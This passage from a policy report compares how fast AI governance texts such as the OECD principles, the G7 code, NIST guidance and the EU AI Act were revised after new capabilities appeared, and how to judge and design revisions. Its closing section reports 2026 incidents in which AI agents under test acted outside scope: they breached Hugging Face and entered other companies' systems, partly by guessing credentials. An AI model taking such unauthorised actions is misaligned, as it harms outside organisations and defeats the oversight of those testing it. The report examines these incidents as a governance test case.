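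| China's safety framework, version 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | 649 | Global AI Governance Initiative, 18 October 2023 | 327 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Not revised | 1,466 by 5 December 2026 | None | – |

The Chinese mandate is the loosest, since the initiative includes no request for such a framework. Digital Policy Alert lists no event for the UNESCO text after its adoption in 2021. UNESCO published its first guidance on generative AI in education about nine months after ChatGPT came out, so it would rank first in the table if guidance counted as a revision.

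Later texts are easier to compare with the ones before them than with ChatGPT:

| Later text | Date | Days since the previous text |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's guidelines, version 1.1 | 28 March 2025 | 343 since version 1.0 |
| China's safety framework, version 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | 371 |
| Australia's Guidance for AI Adoption | 21 October 2025 | 411 |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | January 2026 | About 600 |
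| Japan's guidelines, version 1.2 | 31 March 2026 | 368 |
| G7 reporting framework, version 2.0 | 28 May 2026 | 475 |

Japan, China and Australia each settled into a revision cycle of a little over a year. Most issuers took longer than that to first respond to generative AI, probably because they had to decide who would do the work and what kind of document to write.

### What set the revisions off

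These revisions had five kinds of trigger: a scheduled review, an event or summit, wording that no longer fit, pending legislation and a change of government. Most revisions had more than one trigger.

The OECD's 2024 review and Japan's annual updates were scheduled, so nobody had to prove that something had gone wrong before the work could start. But a scheduled revision can come too early to address a new capability. Japan's ministries issued version 1.2 of their business guidelines on 31 March 2026, just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. If the ministries keep to their usual timetable, the next version should come out around March 2027.

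The Japanese government moved much faster with its AI Basic Plan, which guides its AI policy and was adopted in December 2025. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the government reviewed the plan only about six months later because of rapid advances in AI, and the draft revision highlighted AI-assisted cyberattacks with Claude Mythos in mind. The Japanese prime minister's office announced on 10 July 2026 that the government had settled the draft of a second plan. The prime minister also promised to review the country's AI law so that the state could evaluate high-performance models.

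The agreed draft came about three months after the new capability, faster than any response to ChatGPT in the table. This is the clearest example here of a capability directly causing a revision. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the government was revising its own plan, much of which is about investment.

The G7's code also came from an event. In May 2023 the G7 leaders said they were acting because generative AI was "increasingly prominent across countries and sectors". They were not revising an earlier code or following a review schedule. Summits provide an audience and a deadline, which helps to get a text written, but the G7 has had no comparable push to update its code. The high-level group that G7 ministers considered in October 2026 might provide one. 春夏冬 reports that the group's purpose would include co-ordinating the G7 when a serious and fast-moving development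 in frontier models occurs.

Outdated wording alone rarely prompts a revision. The OECD's definition is the only clear case, and even there a legislature was about to copy the text. The gaps already noted in NIST's definition, Singapore's 2020 framework and a footnote in Japan's guidelines are known but have not been fixed. A defect seems to need some added pressure before it is corrected, such as a deadline or an outside body that plans to use the text.

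Pending legislation probably prompted the OECD's revision in 2023. In Australia, a plan for mandatory guardrails helped bring about the 2024 voluntary standard, which was replaced as the government lost interest in the plan. Voluntary texts that depend on proposed legislation are likely to lose support when the legislation does.

The Trump administration told NIST to remove certain subjects from its risk framework. This was the only trigger in the set that came from a change of government, and the only one unrelated to what AI systems can do. It did not produce a fast revision either, since NIST was still working on the text thirteen months later.

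### Whether generative AI caused the OECD's revision

Ministers adopted the OECD's revised AI principles seventeen months after ChatGPT appeared and 19 days before a deadline that the Council had set in 2019. The committee would have had to deliver a report by May 2024 even if ChatGPT had not been released, so we can infer very little from the date about the effect of generative AI on the revision.

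The 2019 clause required the OECD committee to monitor how governments were implementing the Recommendation and to report on it, but it did not require a revision. The committee approved an implementation report in 2021, and the Council left the wording unchanged afterwards. The 2024 report could easily have had the same result if there had been no new technology to respond to.

Generative AI prompted only part of the OECD's 2024 revision. Of the nine changes to the values-based principles compared earlier, four came mostly from generative AI and a fifth did in part. The OECD lists seven aims for the revision, and only the one on misinformation mentions generative AI. Environmental sustainability, compatible rules between countries and responsible business conduct would have been on the agenda anyway. Without ChatGPT, the OECD would probably have adopted a smaller revision at about the same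 time.

The Council adopted the new definition, by contrast, 196 days before the report was due, though no deadline required it that early. The OECD gave generative AI as a reason for the change, and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act probably explain why it acted early. Generative AI therefore seems to have caused the new definition but only shaped the content of the new principles.

### What goes with speed

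Revisions in the table were not consistently faster when fewer parties were involved. NIST and Singapore's regulator each answer to a single government, yet both took longer than the OECD, which has 38 members. The G7, with seven countries and the EU, was only nine days faster than the OECD was in revising its definition.

The formal decision rule does not predict speed either. The OECD, which needs unanimity, has revised its text twice, while UNESCO, which needs only a simple majority, has not revised its text. How often the deciding body meets seems to matter more. The OECD committee approved the original Recommendation on 15 March 2019, and ministers adopted it 68 days later at their annual meeting. In 2023 the Council took up the new definition at an ordinary meeting, 23 days after the committee had approved it. UNESCO's General Conference meets every two years.

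An existing working group probably speeds up revision. The OECD had a working party on AI from 2022, and the G7, which had no permanent staff, relied on the OECD's. But NIST and Japan's ministries also had experienced people and took longer.

Work with a wider scope generally took longer. The OECD took 343 days for a two-sentence definition and 520 for its principles, while NIST took 603 for a profile with 212 actions. Japan's ministries took 506 days to merge three sets of guidelines and handle almost 4,000 comments. The G7 code is the exception because it has eleven detailed actions and took only 334 days, but much of its wording was borrowed.

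The deadline may be the best predictor of how long a revision takes. Biden's order gave NIST 270 days, and NIST took 269. The OECD finished 19 days before its five-year deadline, and Japan's ministries issued version 1.2 on the last day of the fiscal year. The G7's ministers had to present results by the end of 2023, as Caixin's *G-7 Leaders Agree to Set Up 'Hiroshima Process' to Govern AI* (2023) reported, and they had the code ready two months early and the rest of the package one month early. This suggests that drafters mostly use the time they have, and that some of these texts could have come out sooner. It is less clear whether they would have been as good, given the slip that Japan's ministries apparently introduced in the last weeks of drafting version 1.2.

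With only nine texts and at least five possible explanations, any of these patterns could be chance. The cases are also not independent. The OECD did the research for the G7 code, several governments belonged to both bodies, and Biden signed his order on the day the G7 leaders published their code. Every text in the first table was a response to the same event, ChatGPT's sudden popularity, so it is impossible to separate the effect of that event from the effect of each institution's habits.

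A table of revisions also makes the typical lag look shorter than it is, because principles that their owners have forgotten have no revision date. UNESCO's Recommendation is the only unrevised text here, but there must be many others. A narrow scope may speed up a revision, but it may also result from haste, since a body in a hurry will choose a small change, as the OECD did in 2023.

### How binding law compares

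People often recommend soft law because governments can change it faster than they can change legislation. The EU's AI Act is a useful test of this claim because legislators were still negotiating it when ChatGPT appeared.

| Date | Step | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act, with no rules for general-purpose models | 588 before |
| 6 December 2022 | Member states agree their position, which covers general-purpose AI | 6 |
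| 14 June 2023 | European Parliament adopts its position, with duties for foundation models | 196 |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | 373 |
| 13 June 2024 | The EU signs the Act | 561 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 610 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply | 976 |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes amendments | 1,085 |
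| 2 August 2026 | Date set in the Act for the Commission's power to fine developers of these models | 1,341 |

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems mainly by their purpose, which left no obvious place for a model with no particular purpose. Member states had noticed this well before ChatGPT. Their position of December 2022 extended some duties to general-purpose AI and left the Commission to work out the details. Measured from ChatGPT's release, as for the other texts, their response took six days. That figure is misleading and shows how much the measure depends on its starting date.

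The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. All developers of such models must supply documentation, with some exceptions for open models, and developers of the most capable ones must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. Negotiators agreed on these rules 30 days after the OECD adopted its new definition and 147 days before it adopted its new principles, so the binding law was drafted about as quickly as the soft law.

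The EU could respond to ChatGPT in the AI Act only because the bill was still being negotiated. If ChatGPT had appeared a year after the Act entered into force, the Commission would have had to propose an amendment, and the original proposal took more than three years to become law. The OECD was also lucky in its timing, because it was already preparing its five-year review.

The bigger difference came after adoption. The duties on general-purpose models did not apply until day 976, and the power to fine came a year later. Companies could follow the G7 code from the day it came out, but nobody could punish those that ignored it.

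The Commission first proposed amending the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission wanted the delay mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready and the rules were costly to follow. As with NIST's framework, the first move to revise the text was not a response to new capabilities.

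Binding rules can also be quick. China's measures on generative AI services took effect 258 days after ChatGPT's release, ahead of every text in the first table. One government wrote them for one kind of service, and it did not need other countries to agree.

### The lag against the pace of capability

A lag of seventeen months matters more when the technology is changing quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That was when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The rate for earlier kinds of model was about 6 points a year.

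At 14 points a year, the best score would rise by 13 points in the 334 days the G7 needed for its code and by 20 points in the 520 days the OECD needed for its principles. Twenty points is roughly the gap between o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026.

The people who revised these texts in 2023 and 2024 had an easier time. Epoch AI gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a capability score of 126.2. When the OECD adopted its revised principles in May 2024, the best score was 127.6, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4 was a large jump over GPT-3.5, whose June 2023 version scored only 113. But for more than a year after GPT-4's release, the best systems stayed about as capable as the ones the drafters had studied, which is unlikely to happen again soon.

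Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174 in November 2026. That is above the 168 that Epoch AI's September trend line gives for that week, and at the top of the range Epoch AI expected for the next leading model. The best score a year earlier was 150, about 24 points lower.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch AI calculates the index, so scores from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable. Measurement is also getting harder in general. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this for the abilities most relevant to AI research, based on tests of public models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

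A higher score does not by itself make a principle out of date. The OECD had to change its definition because of a new kind of output, but the definition still covers AI agents even though the best score has since risen by almost 50 points. Higher scores are much more likely to make detailed guidance out of date. NIST published its profile, which included fairly reassuring evidence on biological weapons, in July 2024, when the best score was 130.

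## How to judge whether a revision worked

Four questions help to judge a revision: whether the new wording covers the new systems, whether governments carry it into their own texts, whether companies change what they do, and whether harm falls. The later questions matter more, but they are harder to answer and there is less evidence on them. A body can revise its principles quickly and still achieve none of these results.

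### Whether the wording covers the new systems

Judging whether a revision worked takes only its text and a few AI systems that appeared after it was adopted. For each system, a reader can pick a concrete problem and work out which clause applies, who has to act and what they have to do.

The OECD's revisions are stronger on scope than on duties. They cover both AI agents and a chatbot that falsely accuses someone, but contain little about an agent's permissions or what the developer owes that person. Checking only whether the text applies would make the revisions look successful in both cases.

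Drafters are poorly placed to run this test because they remember what they meant. Other readers can differ a lot. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, when two of them independently judged whether 16 companies had met 30 parts of the commitments the White House obtained in 2023 and 2024. The two agreed on 363 of 480 yes-or-no judgements, or 76%. About half the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. A body that has revised a text could give it to two outsiders with the same list of problems. If they disagree about a clause, the clause probably needs more work.

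### Whether governments carry it into their own texts

A government text that changed because of a revision is much better evidence that the revision worked than a text that merely agrees with the OECD AI Principles, since almost every government favours fair, safe and transparent AI. The OECD's 2024 review mostly gives examples of the weaker kind. Denmark and Ireland built the principles into guidelines for their public sectors, Mexico used them for recommendations on personal data, and the UK's white paper on AI was in line with them. These examples also predate the May 2024 wording, so at best they show that the 2019 text had influence.

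The 2023 definition clearly passes, because EU legislators adopted most of it in the AI Act. The best-documented effect of the 2024 principles is on the OECD's own work, since the OECD traces its due diligence guidance to that revision. According to AlgeriaTech's *What the OECD published and why now*, every OECD member, 17 partner governments and the EU supported the guidance. This support is a consequence of the revision, but it does not show that any government changed its own documents.

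To find national effects, researchers could search national guidelines for phrases that the revision introduced, such as "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely". If this phrase appears in a 2025 guideline, it almost certainly came from the revision, but a mention of fairness could have come from many sources. This method would miss governments that adopted the substance in their own words.

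The OECD's database of national policies is large but of limited use for judging whether a revision worked. By January 2024 the 46 Adherents and the EU had reported 850 initiatives to it, or about 18 each, compared with about seven for each of the other jurisdictions. But most Adherents are wealthy countries with large civil services, which would publish more policies anyway. Comparisons over time are also difficult because in July 2025 the OECD introduced a new collection tool, the Policy Navigator, which its *AI Risk & Accountability* page describes as "dramatically increasing coverage". A higher count after that date will partly reflect better collection.

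In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index to track progress in implementing the Recommendation. It combines 28 indicators into a comparison of member countries. But the index is built around the five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research and skills, and leaves out the five values-based principles. Most of the changes that generative AI prompted in 2024 were to those principles, so the index cannot be used to judge whether the changes had any effect. It also has no edition from before the revision.

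A better comparison would start from *The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on*, which collects policy examples for each of the ten principles as of May 2023, before either revision. If the OECD repeated the exercise with the same method, it could see which principles governments had acted on since, at least among the policies they chose to report.

UNESCO's experience suggests that take-up is weak evidence that a revision worked, because governments also adopt texts that have not been revised. According to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), Nigeria used UNESCO's Recommendation as the model for its 2025 AI strategy, and Kenya, Ghana and Mauritius also drew on it. UNESCO has an interest in reporting this, but the examples are specific and anyone can check them. Governments were still drawing on the 2021 text well after ChatGPT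 appeared, although UNESCO had not revised it. Practical help with writing a strategy may matter more to them than up-to-date wording.

Governments do not always follow their own AI policies closely when they use AI themselves. Australian federal agencies publish statements about their use of AI. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) reports that the statements vary widely in what they disclose, with gaps between policy and practice. They explain who is responsible for AI in an agency better than they explain how a particular system works.

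### Whether companies change what they do

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO collected data on 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. A language model read each company's public documents and recorded only what the company had stated explicitly. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their own entries. The study found that 43.7% of the companies had an AI strategy or guidelines, but only 13% named a governance framework they followed. UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*, a launch notice, gives the 13% figure as one in ten. The study also found that 12.4% reported a policy on human oversight of AI systems, and 72% reported no assessment of AI's impact.

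Among the companies that named a framework, 53% cited the EU's AI Act, 12% cited NIST's framework and 10% cited technical standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC. The survey also listed the OECD AI Principles, the G7 process and UNESCO's Recommendation, but all three ranked lower, so at most slightly more than 1% of all the companies cited each one. Companies may still follow these texts without naming them, or follow them indirectly, since the AI Act contains much of the OECD's definition of an AI system. But companies that name a framework mostly choose one that a regulator can enforce.

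In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked the simpler question of whether companies publicly acknowledged any AI risks. They compared documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies with a list of 24 risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, and the researchers estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly listed.

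Both studies measure what companies publish, and a company may do more than it publishes. Saeri and colleagues emailed most of the companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied.

Studies of specific promises come closer to testing whether voluntary texts work. Wang and colleagues counted each part of the White House commitments as met only if the company had published evidence by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, lowest at 13%. These results are also relevant to the G7 code, which reuses much of the commitments' wording.

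Some of the detailed scores can be misleading. The average for protecting model weights is 23% in the results but 17% in the abstract, because Palantir is scored at 100% in the detailed table and counted as zero in the abstract. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but half of the companies met that commitment automatically because they made no audio or image models.

More importantly, the scores do not show what signing changed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly measure which companies found it easy to sign.

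Companies made a more demanding promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when they agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The standard is high, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices. But a company that copied the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better without developing new practices. The scores don't measure whether companies followed their frameworks.

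Disclosure may also be getting worse. GeekWire's *AI's annual physical surfaces one big surprise* reports on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades major developers on how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in one year, after two years of gains. Changes in the index's criteria could explain part of the drop, but less disclosure is the opposite of what the OECD asked for in 2024, when it added capabilities, limitations and data sources to its transparency principle.

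Research on climate reporting offers a model for a convincing study. Saeri and colleagues cite a finding that after the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. That study had a date on which the rule changed and a comparison group the rule didn't cover, both of which the studies of AI companies lack. The simplest improvement would be to score companies shortly before a revision and again a year or two later.

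### Whether harm falls

Reducing harm is the main reason to have principles on safety and fairness, but nobody can yet say whether revising them has reduced it. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor counts incidents that the news media report. Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* reports that Cormann also presented data from press reports at a summit in India in 2026. Counts like these rise when journalists become more interested in AI or when more people use it. Saeri and colleagues note that among US companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% by August. If incidents at those companies rose by about a quarter over the same months, that would not show that AI had become more dangerous.

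Press counts are even less useful for tracking rare and severe harms, because there may be no incidents before or after a revision. Expert judgement is a partial substitute. In a companion survey by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed. Asking the same experts again after a major revision would show whether they had become less worried, but not whether the revision was the reason.

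A comparison group is also hard to find. Developers usually sell the same model in countries that have accepted the OECD Recommendation and in those that have not, so a safer model would reduce harm in both.

The test is more practical for a narrow, common harm. A developer could count complaints about false statements per million users before and after it changed how it handled such statements. Few companies publish the records this needs, but some will now come from binding law. The EU has rules on incident reports, and a California law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. Officials will see these reports first, and researchers may never see them, since California does not make its reports public.

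### How revisions fail

Drafters can write a revision that deals with the last jump in capability but not the next one. The sign of this is a text that lists the problems of one kind of product but provides no way to find others. Many companies' safety frameworks have this fault. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and hacking, and that nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for having an internal process to identify new areas of risk. A set of principles with the same fault can look fine for a year or two, so the coverage test is worth repeating whenever a new kind of system comes into wide use.

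Wording can also be so vague that nobody has to change anything. A reader can detect this by asking which company would have to do something differently, and what. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for the White House commitment to protect children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit any constructive step, and the commitment set no stricter standard. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development.

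Some revisions go unread, which surveys of companies and errors in other people's summaries can reveal. A guide that gives the wrong number of OECD principles, or an official page that still has part of the 2019 wording, suggests that the new text has not reached everyone who relies on it. Checking which version people quote takes little effort and does not depend on companies answering a questionnaire.

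Another current version of the same text can contradict a revision by giving a different answer to the same question. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry, such as GPT-4. By September the White House had changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best model. So only the second version covered a model that was better than the company's previous best but weaker than GPT-4. Japan's latest guidelines and their official outline also differ on which AI systems the G7 principles cover.

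Politics can undo a revision, as the Trump administration's instructions to NIST showed. The sign is a deletion unrelated to any new evidence about AI. Companies do something similar when they weaken their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found several such cases with no clear justification, and pointed out that without a record of changes, an outsider cannot tell a sensible correction from a retreat. The White House commitments formally survived the change of president, unlike Biden's executive order on AI, but that may not mean much because the White House had never set up a way to check whether companies kept them.

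### Whether principles are a cover for inaction

Critics often say that non-binding principles let governments and companies appear to act while avoiding burdensome rules. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing. Saeri and colleagues cite research on environmental and social reporting in which companies disclosed information strategically instead of changing their practices. Data from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO fit this pattern. A company will find it hard to oversee its AI models if it does not know which ones it uses, yet 40% of companies reported oversight of AI by their board or a committee and only 2.7% reported a formal register of their models.

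One argument for voluntary texts is that they prepare later law. They give legislators tested wording, show which demands companies can meet, and make it harder for companies to call those demands impossible. The EU, for example, used the OECD's definition of an AI system. Companies promised safety frameworks in Seoul, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and a California law now both require similar ones. Climate reporting also began with inconsistent voluntary disclosure, moved to a common framework in 2017, and then became part of mandatory standards.

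Climate reporting supports the reply less than it seems to. British emissions fell after reporting became a legal requirement in 2013, before the common framework existed. The fall is good evidence that mandatory reporting works, but little evidence about whether the voluntary stage helped.

Weak voluntary frameworks can also weaken the laws that enforce them. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. A company that promised only to "consider" pausing development can hardly violate that promise, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

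Whether it is fair to call a revision a cover for inaction depends mostly on what the government does next. The charge is hard to make against the OECD's revised definition, which was part of a political agreement on the AI Act within a month of the OECD adopting it. The charge is stronger against Australia's 2024 standard, which was supposed to prepare companies for mandatory guardrails that the government then dropped. Principles may also delay legislation by letting a minister answer that standards already exist. None of the scoring studies could detect that effect, because they measure what companies do, not which laws governments decided not to write.

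## How to prepare a text for the next jump in capability

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma in governing new technology. A technology is cheap to change while it is young, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, whole industries depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol, which oil and car companies had come to rely on long before governments restricted it.

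Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this, so he advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and continuing to look for signs that they need correcting. A drafter of AI principles therefore has to make the text easy to change and give somebody the job of noticing when it needs changing, but does not have to guess what AI systems will do in 2030. Wording also becomes harder to change over time. EU law now contains most of the OECD's definition of an AI system, so a further OECD amendment would leave the two texts out of step.

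Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert that the pacing problem, in which law falls behind technology, has two causes. Legislators write laws as if technology stood still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at adapting them. In later work on AI, Marchant favoured soft law as a partial answer, because organisations can adopt it quickly, try several versions at once and apply it across borders. He accepted that it is hard to enforce and that there is often too much of it for anyone to follow. With the ethicist Wendell Wallach, he proposed a committee to co-ordinate the texts.

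The measured lags suggest that soft law can change quickly but does not necessarily do so. Its speed depends partly on four choices drafters make when writing the text.

### Fixed dates and event triggers

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a good place to study these choices because its drafters thought about updates from the start. Companies can voluntarily use the code to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) covers only the most advanced models.

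Companies that sign this chapter write a safety framework and must reassess it every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate. The chapter lists three examples: a material change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss, and a material change in the risks from a model, for instance because it has gained new capabilities. The incident can involve "similar models", so one company's accident can start a review at its competitors. The reassessment must also cover the next 12 months.

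Combining a review date with an event trigger is better than using either alone. A date lets companies plan, but it can fall just before a new capability appears, as Japan's 2026 update did. An event trigger responds to the capability itself, but under the code the company decides whether the event has happened, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it hasn't.

The code's terms for its own review are weaker than those it sets for companies. The European Commission has promised that its AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on these models, will review the code at least every two years. Counting from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The AI Office "may" also facilitate updates in response to new technology, changed risks or experience with the law, but no event obliges anyone to act.

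The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the code. In a statement that accompanied the final version, available with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs asked for three kinds of updates: a regular review, perhaps every two years; emergency updates that could take effect immediately, in very rare cases; and continuous guidance from the AI Office on how to comply in light of new developments. The Commission has offered a regular review and said it may propose a streamlined process.

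A sensible review clause for a set of principles would set a date no more than two or three years away and list a few events that would also trigger a review. It should name who decides whether an event qualifies and give them a deadline, such as 60 days, to publish a reasoned answer, which could be that no change is needed. The OECD's clause has only dates, and the next is in 2029.

### A stable core and changeable annexes

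NIST and Singapore showed that companion documents can keep a framework stable while the advice around it changes. It is harder to decide what belongs in the framework and what belongs in the companion documents. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold in the law itself, and presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The code's chairs, who had written their chapter for about five to 15 companies, warned that this threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, many of them no longer near the frontier.

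The EU had at least planned for this by letting the Commission update the threshold without a new law. But that power only helps if the Commission uses it, and its page on the code, last updated in July 2026, still gives the old number.

As a rough test, a sentence belongs in the core text if governments would still want it after all of today's AI products had disappeared. "People should be able to challenge a harmful output" passes. Lists of outputs, thresholds, testing methods and examples of misuse fail, and belong in an annex. If the core text has to include a list, the words "such as" leave room for new items, as in the OECD's definition of an AI system.

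Drafters can also tell readers how to interpret the core when it does not fit a new capability. Because AI develops so quickly, Samwald and colleagues included a recital under which signatories read every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks. This makes it harder for a company to avoid a commitment through a gap in its wording. The approach works less well for principles with conflicting purposes, such as encouraging innovation and preventing harm, since each reader can choose the purpose that suits them.

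### Who may change the text without a full vote

An annex is only useful if a smaller body can change it. The OECD's digital committee has a standing instruction to develop guidance, so it can explain how the principles apply to AI agents without asking the Council to reopen them. The governments on the Council also have delegates on the committee, so a determined objector could still obstruct the guidance, but nobody has to agree to new wording in the Recommendation.

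The EU delegates more. *Article 56 Codes of practice*, part of the AI Act, lets the Commission approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, and tasks the AI Office with encouraging its review. This route can be slow. The article required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published the general-purpose AI code about ten weeks late, a year after the start of a drafting process that involved more than 1,400 people. The chairs thought later reviews could be lighter.

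The objection to delegation is that officials can gradually write policy that governments never accepted. UNESCO's minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in class is a harmless example. Three limits would reduce the risk. The smaller body could be allowed to explain existing duties and add examples, but not create new duties. Its guidance could expire after, say, four years unless the full membership confirms it. It could also publish a record of each change and the reason for it, as the EU code already requires of companies when they update their frameworks.

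### Evidence that starts a review

Drafters can get the information they need about new capabilities and their risks from scientific reports. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in the UK. It summarises research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses, and does not recommend particular policies. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in October and November, because a year was considered too long to wait, and the second full edition came out in February 2026. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk.

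The United Nations now has its own panel of 40 experts, who come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. It presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all member states. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening, Secretary-General António Guterres drew three warnings from the science, about the speed of AI's spread and its growing independence from human oversight, the concentration of computing power and talent in a few companies and countries, and the difficulty of telling truth from persuasive falsehood. The next Dialogue is in New York in 2027.

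The panel's report will be harder for a government to dismiss than one by a single company or rival country, because the panel's experts are nominated worldwide. But its warnings are too general to show which clause of which text needs changing, and an annual report can miss a lot. For example, OpenAI disclosed the first of the year's big agent incidents later in the same month.

Neither report triggers a revision, because no set of principles refers to them. Connecting the reports to the principles would take one sentence requiring the responsible committee to decide, within three months of each report, whether any clause needs changing and to publish its answer. Governments that disagree about AI risk could accept this more easily than a change to the principles, since it commits them only to reading the reports and replying.

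Forecasts would give earlier notice than the other kinds of evidence, which arrive after a model's release. Under the EU code, companies estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached, and explain their assumptions. The AI Office sees the full frameworks, so it could learn of an expected capability before anyone releases it. Companies have an interest in looking careful, so their estimates need checking against outside evidence.

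Someone also needs the time to read all this. In 2025 the chairs complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and asked for a foresight unit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the office presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to its advisory forum. The OECD or the G7 could use regular reviews like this to trigger revisions of their principles.

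### A worked example: agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents had acted on real organisations during tests. These incidents are a good test case for the OECD Recommendation, which governments last revised in May 2024.

- **OpenAI.** On 21 July, OpenAI said that its unreleased models had caused a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills at the time. It first treated the incident mainly as a security matter. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it later attributed the break-in to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.
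- **Anthropic.** Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.
- **UK AI Security Institute.** This government body tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).
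- **Google.** On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies, partly by guessing credentials, as Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported.

The harm happened in tests, some of them on models that no customer could use. Nobody had told the models to attack real outsiders, and the victims were not users of the systems. The table compares these facts with the current wording of the OECD Recommendation. Both columns of findings are judgements.

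| Clause | What applies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Outputs that influence "virtual environments", such as another company's servers | Nothing essential |
| Lifecycle | Testing is one of the listed phases | Nothing essential |
| AI actors | Developers, contractors that build tests, and government testers | How they divide responsibility |
| 1.2(b) Safeguards | Human oversight during a test | Actions that no person intended; the listed risks come from how people use a system |
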